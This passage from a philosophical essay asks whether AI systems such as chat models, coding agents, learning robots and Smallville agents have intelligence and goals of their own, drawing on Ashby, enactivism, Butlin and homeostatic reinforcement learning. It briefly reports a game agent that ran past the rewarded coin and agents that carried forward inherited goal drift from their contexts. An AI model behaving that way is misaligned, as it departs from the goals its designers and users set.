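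*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, and that Chollet's may be so narrow that its benchmark measures only a talent for one class of puzzle.

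#### A case the definitions rank differently

Suppose two agents take the same action after every possible history. One is a complete table like Block's, and the other starts with very little knowledge and learns from the results of its actions. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score because it depends only on which action follows which history. Chollet's definition rates the learner much higher because the table's makers supplied all its skill in advance. Correcting a few of the table's rows so that it avoids the mistakes the learner makes while learning would raise its score above the learner's on Legg and Hutter's formula, but Chollet's definition would still rate the learner higher.

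Albus's account doesn't clearly rank the two agents. Both act appropriately, but the table stores far more information and the learner has the better algorithm.

Each definition suits a different purpose. A definition based on performance, however the system achieves it, suits judging what a system could accomplish, including what damage it could do. One based on how efficiently the system learns is more useful for predicting how it will cope with a problem that nobody prepared it for.

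### Six systems compared

A yes-or-no answer hides most of the differences between these systems, so comparing them by ability is more useful. In this comparison, the chess program searches possible moves by fixed rules, the network pass is a single run of an image classifier, the chat model has no tools, and the robot is designed to adjust its weights while it works.

| System | Error feedback | Prediction | Change of its own rules | Disturbances it handles | Model |
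|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Very few: changes in heat loss that its heater can offset | At most a trivial one |
| Chess program | Partly: it responds to each new position but has no reference value | Yes, many moves ahead | No | Any legal reply, but not a change in the rules | Yes, the rules of chess |
| One network pass | No | Not of its surroundings | No | Variations in the picture like those in training | Information in its weights, with no effects of actions |
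| Chat model | Partly, if the user points out mistakes | Yes, of the next token | Only through the conversation | Many topics and phrasings, but only in text | Partly: how much is disputed |
| Coding agent | Yes, from test results | Yes, though unreliably | Through its context and saved notes | Many kinds of software fault, within the limits of its tools | Partly, in its weights and notes |
| Robot that learns as it works | Yes, from its sensors | Yes, if it learns what its actions do | Yes, in its weights | Depends on its body and training, but can include wear and new surroundings | Yes, if it learns what its actions do |

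The abilities don't increase together. The chess program predicts further ahead than most people can, but it can play only that game. The thermostat has the clearest error feedback in the table but very little of the other abilities.

The chat model and the coding agent can also run on the same language model's weights and still have different entries in several columns. This explains part of the disagreement between the two arguments, since each can be right about a different system. Someone who calls deep learning mere optimisation is often thinking of a network that turns one input into one output, while someone impressed by how a system recovers from failure is thinking of an agent with tools and a memory.

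### Fixed weights and learning on the job

The column for changing rules is the hardest to fill in. Ashby's second loop changes a system's rule of response when a vital variable goes outside its limits. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its behaviour can change a great deal as its context grows, so it is hard to say whether it has a second loop.

An example from Legg and Hutter shows why the answer depends on how one describes the system. A player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses and one head in only 32%. A player who keeps a tally will notice this and switch to guessing two.

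One can describe the player as switching from the rule "guess one" to the rule "guess two", or as following the single rule "guess whatever the tally favours" throughout. Legg and Hutter describe every agent in the second way, as one rule that maps the whole history to the next action. On that description, no agent ever changes its rule, not even a person who learns to play the piano.

Ashby's homeostat can also be described either as changing its rule or as following a fixed one. Its switches changed how the magnets affected each other, but the wiring that moved the switches stayed the same. If the switch positions count as part of the rule, so can the text in a language model's context. The important question is then whether the text has the same function as the switches. Suppose a coding agent's tests fail three times, and it writes in its notes that a settings file overrides the value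 it has been editing. From then on it edits the settings file. This is a second loop in Ashby's sense, because a measured failure caused a lasting change in how the agent responds. A chat model that changes the subject when the user does has not adapted in this way, because no vital variable went out of bounds.

The coding agent's loop can select only among behaviours that its fixed weights make possible. This limitation doesn't disqualify it, since the homeostat was likewise limited to the settings on its switches.

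A more serious limitation is that the change may not last beyond the task. If nobody saves the notes, the next session starts from the same weights, and the agent may edit the wrong value three times again. Saved notes help only if the agent finds, reads and acts on them. A longer record can also do harm. In the 2026 experiments on inherited goal drift, the agents continued the mistakes they found in their contexts.

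Continual learning aims to let a network keep changing its weights without losing what it has already learned. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT described SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training examples from a new text and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that make the updated model better at answering questions about the text. This is a second loop that acts on the weights. But as the researchers added texts one after another, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Ashby thought a large system must keep old and new adaptations separate, and SEAL doesn't yet do this.

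Nested Learning, proposed by Google researchers in the same year, comes closer to Ashby's remedy. It lets parts of a model update at different speeds, so some can adapt to the current text while others change slowly and retain older knowledge. Such designs, and layers like MesaNet's that solve a small fitting problem as they process the input, also make "fixed weights" a less exact description, since some of the numbers that act as weights change with the input.

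Lasting change should not be a condition of intelligence, though. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a patient with severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of facts or events, but he could hold a conversation and scored above average on an intelligence test. Nobody concluded from his memory loss that he had stopped being intelligent. He reasoned with what he had learned before the operation and what he could keep in mind at the time, much as a language model relies on its training and its context. The parallel is not exact, because he could still learn some new movements, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror.

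## Goals given from outside and goals of a system's own

Henry Molaison still wanted things after surgery left him unable to form new memories, but many people would say that a thermostat wants nothing, because someone else set its target temperature and it is no worse off if the room stays cold. By this reasoning, a controller has no purpose of its own if someone else sets its reference value, however well it corrects errors.

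In a 1953 critique of cybernetics aimed largely at Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purpose of the people who fired it, much as a hammer serves a carpenter. Jonas thought feedback could explain how an animal's senses guide its movements, but not the need that makes it move. A living body continually replaces its own material, so it has to keep acting to exist, while a machine can be switched off for a year and still be the same machine.

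### From self-production to norms

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this feature of living things autopoiesis, or self-production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it using the example of a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and lipids. These fold and assemble in the cell's regulated interior, and some form the membrane and transport proteins that keep the interior regulated. Each process depends on the others, and together they produce the cell.

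Maturana and Varela at first denied that self-production gives living things purposes, which they thought existed only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and the idea became central to enactivism, which holds that minds arise from the way living bodies act to maintain themselves. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone separates only the living from the dead. For some states of a living organism to be better for it than others, the organism must also detect that it is heading for trouble and act in time to avoid it. This is close to keeping Ashby's essential variables within limits, where the organism's own chemistry sets the limits.

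The enactivist case against artificial goals runs as follows:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if success or failure matters to the system itself.
2. Success or failure matters only to a system that must act to keep itself in existence.
3. Present AI systems do not have to do this.
4. Therefore they have no goals of their own.

### A torpedo, a bacterium, a robot and a hunger striker

The torpedo fits the argument easily. It succeeds by destroying itself, and if it misses, the failure matters only to the navy.

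*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses a bacterium that swims towards sugar to illustrate three conditions for agency. The bacterium produces itself and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (individuality). Its own chemistry makes sugar good for it and poisons bad for it (normativity). It swims instead of drifting, so it is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings (interactional asymmetry).

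But what the bacterium senses can differ from what is good for it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. An enactivist can call this a mistake because the movement does nothing to keep the cell alive. One could also call it a mistake on the grounds that the bacterium has those receptors only because they led its ancestors to food. This second explanation doesn't depend on anything mattering to the cell.

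Showing that a system would fall apart also doesn't show that falling apart would be bad for it. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if it stops, yet nobody thinks that going out is bad for the flame. Jaeger distinguishes organisms from flames because an organism also builds the structures that channel its processes, such as enzymes and membranes. That is a real difference in organisation, but he would need a further argument to show why it makes anything matter to the organism.

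In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built robots in Bristol that he called tortoises, and it is harder to say whether their goals were their own or given from outside. With a full battery, a tortoise approached dim lights and turned away from bright ones. As the battery ran down, the bright lamp in its hutch stopped repelling it, so it drove inside, recharged and left again. It had to act to keep running, and it returned to the hutch without anyone steering it.

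Jonas's distinction still excludes the tortoise, because a tortoise with a flat battery continues to exist and works again when someone charges it, whereas a starved bacterium decays. But some living things can also stop and restart, such as bacteria that form spores and lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism. And an engineer could make the tortoise more fragile by storing its settings in a memory that a flat battery erases. If the fragile tortoise has a goal of its own, engineers can easily create such goals. If it doesn't, having to act to stay in existence isn't enough, and the argument has to rest on the tortoise's inability to make its own parts.

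A hunger strike raises the opposite difficulty, because the striker's goal is clearly her own but pursuing it threatens her survival. Jaeger attributes most self-sacrifice in nature to its benefits for offspring, relatives and others of the same species. He treats human suicide as an exception and says that overcoming the survival instinct takes considerable effort. Even if he is right, a goal that takes great effort and threatens a person's survival is still a goal, and the need to stay alive doesn't explain it.

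Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer. They think a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through action and generates its own norms, so the hunger striker acts to preserve who she is even though this harms her body. This saves the argument by changing what must sustain itself from a living body to a pattern of behaviour. Some language-model agents have a faint version of such a pattern. In the experiments on inherited goal drift, agents read a record of earlier trades, acted in keeping with it and so extended it. The record was thin and ended with the run. Still, if patterns of behaviour can generate norms, lacking a metabolism no longer rules out having goals of one's own, and an enactivist has to specify how rich the pattern must be.

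### Where the system ends

Whether a goal comes from outside also depends on what one counts as the system. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, made this a subject of its own, which he called second-order cybernetics. It studies the observer along with the observed system, because the observer helps decide where the system ends and what its goal is.

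A thermostat set to 20 degrees gets its goal from outside if the system is the thermostat alone. If the system also includes the householder, who turns up the dial when she feels chilly, the goal is her comfort and comes from inside. Setting the dial to 20 is one of the actions this larger system takes to pursue that goal.

The choice of what to count as the system is wider for language models. Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to say what the agent in GPT would be, since it could be the numbers passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform them or the hardware underneath, among other candidates. With a coding agent, one could also include the harness, the saved notes and the person who typed the request, and a system that includes the person has had a goal of its own from the start.

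An observer may choose which variables to study, just as an observer chooses which beliefs to ascribe to a thermostat. But Powers's test can show whether the system controls those variables, so goals aren't a matter of taste. Enactivists can add that a bacterium makes its own membrane, so no one else needs to draw its boundary. This is a good reason to think there is a fact about where a bacterium ends, but it doesn't show that only systems that make their own boundaries can have goals.

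### Functions that come from a history

The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others derive norms from the past. On their view, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective, even though nothing matters to a heart.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) extends this to training, which preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. He acknowledges that persisting because of an effect isn't always enough to give something a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may persist because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. He therefore draws on an account that ties functions to particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

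The heart also shows that something can have a function without having a goal. Butlin holds that a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to "instrumental value", meaning that it favours outputs for what they make possible later. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it could never learn to choose an answer for its effect on later ones. DQN, a network that learned Atari games by Q-learning, could learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a position where it can score more. Butlin counts DQN as an agent, even after training ends, but not AlexNet.

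Oddly, this implies that a second network trained to copy DQN's recorded moves would not be an agent. Butlin accepts this, because the copy's training only compared each move with a recorded one and did not depend on what the move led to. In an extreme case, the two networks could end up with identical weights. They would then play the same way, so knowing which one was the agent would not help predict what either would do. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

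A system's behaviour may not even fit the function it has because of its history. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin had been rewarded for reaching coins. By the historical standard, its habits are for getting the coin, and running past it is a malfunction. But assuming that the agent is heading for the end of the level gives a better prediction of where it will go next.

Selection gives systems a standard of success, but meeting it need not be good for them. A parent bird that dies drawing a predator away from its nest is doing what selection favoured. Millikan's approach therefore doesn't show that anything matters to a trained network. It does give a reason to doubt that anything has to, since hearts and networks can succeed or fail even if nothing matters to them.

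### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Jaeger argues that an algorithm's goals always come ultimately from outside, from whoever supplied its instructions, data and objective. But people don't choose to get hungry, bacteria didn't choose to stay alive, and many other human goals come from parents, teachers and advertisers. If a goal that came from outside couldn't be a system's own, hardly any goals would qualify.

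An inherited or borrowed goal can still fit a person well or badly. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, whose state of mind makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. This state has no connection with anything else he cares about. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin used this case in a 2024 paper to distinguish goals from desires. In his account, a desire takes part in practical reasoning and comes from a process that tends to make desires fit together. For example, someone whose wish for solitude keeps spoiling her friendships may come to want solitude or friendship less.

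The slides apply this to Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents. One agent, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected suggestions. But the designers had fixed the agents' goals, and the agents' periodic reflection changed only their memories. Whether a system can revise its goals is a more useful criterion than where they came from. A system doesn't need a metabolism to meet it, and researchers could build an agent meant to revise its goals when they conflict and test whether it does.

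How intelligently a system pursues a goal is a separate matter from where the goal came from. A codebreaker who works on a message because her commander ordered it is no less intelligent than one who does it as a hobby. Jaeger disagrees partly because he includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" among the seven characteristics of general intelligence. By that definition, a system without its own goals lacks general intelligence, however well it reasons or learns. Choosing good subgoals is part of competence, and agents already do this. A coding agent that decides to look for a settings file has set itself a subgoal, just as a bacterium looking for sugar is pursuing a subgoal that helps it stay alive.

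### Positions on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the condition of individuality, because a model is not the product of its own activity, and that of normativity, because its loss function came from outside. Models only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry, because they respond to prompts, although agent software makes them more of a source of their own behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains his agency by leaving himself notes. If notes are enough for him, a lack of memory can't disqualify an agent that keeps notes, so their case has to rest on the other conditions.

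They argue that models lack norms of their own partly on the grounds that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. This is poor evidence, because DeepSeek reported that R1 had begun to re-examine its own steps. That behaviour doesn't establish that R1 has norms of its own, since its training rewarded correct answers.

Jaeger goes further and denies that any algorithm could be an agent, even inside a robot. He allows that a program can simulate self-production, but points out that engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, whereas a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them. He predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. Jaeger's argument holds only if pursuing a goal is more like digesting, which a simulation doesn't actually do, than like calculating, which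 it does. The separation of software from hardware doesn't show which it is.

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) argue that genuine understanding depends on acting on the world, because action constantly tests a model. An organism's internal model has to predict and control what the organism will sense when it acts, because its life depends on this, while generative AI learns what they call passive models. The contrast fits a network trained on a fixed collection of text well, but it fits a coding agent less well, because the agent makes an edit and finds out whether it was right, though its survival doesn't depend on the result.

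Other researchers accept that artificial systems can be agents, sometimes because they define agency less strictly. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and they grant AI systems some degree of it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a threshold for agency based on how a system's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and surroundings influence its actions and goals. Neither definition requires that anything matter to the system.

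Butlin's verdict depends on the type of system. In 2022 he argued that basic language models are not agents, because during training their predictions don't affect what they receive next. In the 2024 paper, according to the slides, he considered basic chatbots borderline cases and accepted, with reservations, that chatbots trained with human feedback are agents. He also accepted the Smallville characters as agents. His clearest case was Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the evaluation in later ones. He still doubted that any existing language agent had desires.

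Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, describe language agents as pursuing goals specified in natural language and stored in readable form. In later work discussed in the slides, they argue that such agents plausibly have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories of mind. They deny that a marionette has beliefs and desires of its own, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. A language agent passes this test, since no designer had beliefs about each sentence it would write. But a homing torpedo passes too, because nobody decided on each turn of its rudder. The test can therefore rule systems out, but passing it does not show that a system has desires.

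### Reward as a return to a set point

Engineers can build something like bodily need into a learning system. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the fulfilment of a physiological need. Each regulated variable, such as water or temperature, has a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

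r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of water, D is the square of its distance from the set point, and the reward is the drop in D. A drink of 4 units cuts the shortage to 6, so D falls from 100 to 36 and the reward is 64. If the animal is only 2 units short, the same drink takes it 2 units past the set point, so D stays at 4 and the reward is zero. If it is already at the set point, the reward is −16.

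Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. With later rewards discounted by γ per step, as in Q-learning, the rewards add up to

Σ γᵗr(t) = D(0) − (1 − γ)(D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive D(0), so it gets the most reward by minimizing its future deviations, with early ones counting most. This equivalence requires the discount factor γ to be less than 1. If later rewards counted in full, the total would be the starting drive minus the final drive, and an animal that stayed thirsty for two days before drinking would get as much reward as one that drank immediately.

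The theory can also explain why animals act before any error occurs. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and rats that repeatedly receive it after a signal learn to warm themselves when the signal comes. In the model, they do this because warming up early reduces the deviation that alcohol then causes. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to how dopamine signals vary with an animal's need for salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses neural networks to model feeding.

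Simulations like these can support the theory's account of how needs shape learning, but they can't show that a simulated animal has needs. The programmer chose the set points, and if the simulated water level falls to zero, nothing is dehydrated and the program can be restarted. A robot that learned to keep its real motors from overheating would have more at stake, like the tortoise that had to find its hutch. Its set points would still come from an engineer, but the rat's also came from outside, through natural selection.

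Even that robot might feel nothing when its motors got hot. In the slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin separates the question of whether a system is conscious from that of what else it needs for an experience to feel good or bad. A drop in D does not settle either question. Feeling does not depend on skill either, since a newborn baby presumably feels hunger but can do little about it except cry.
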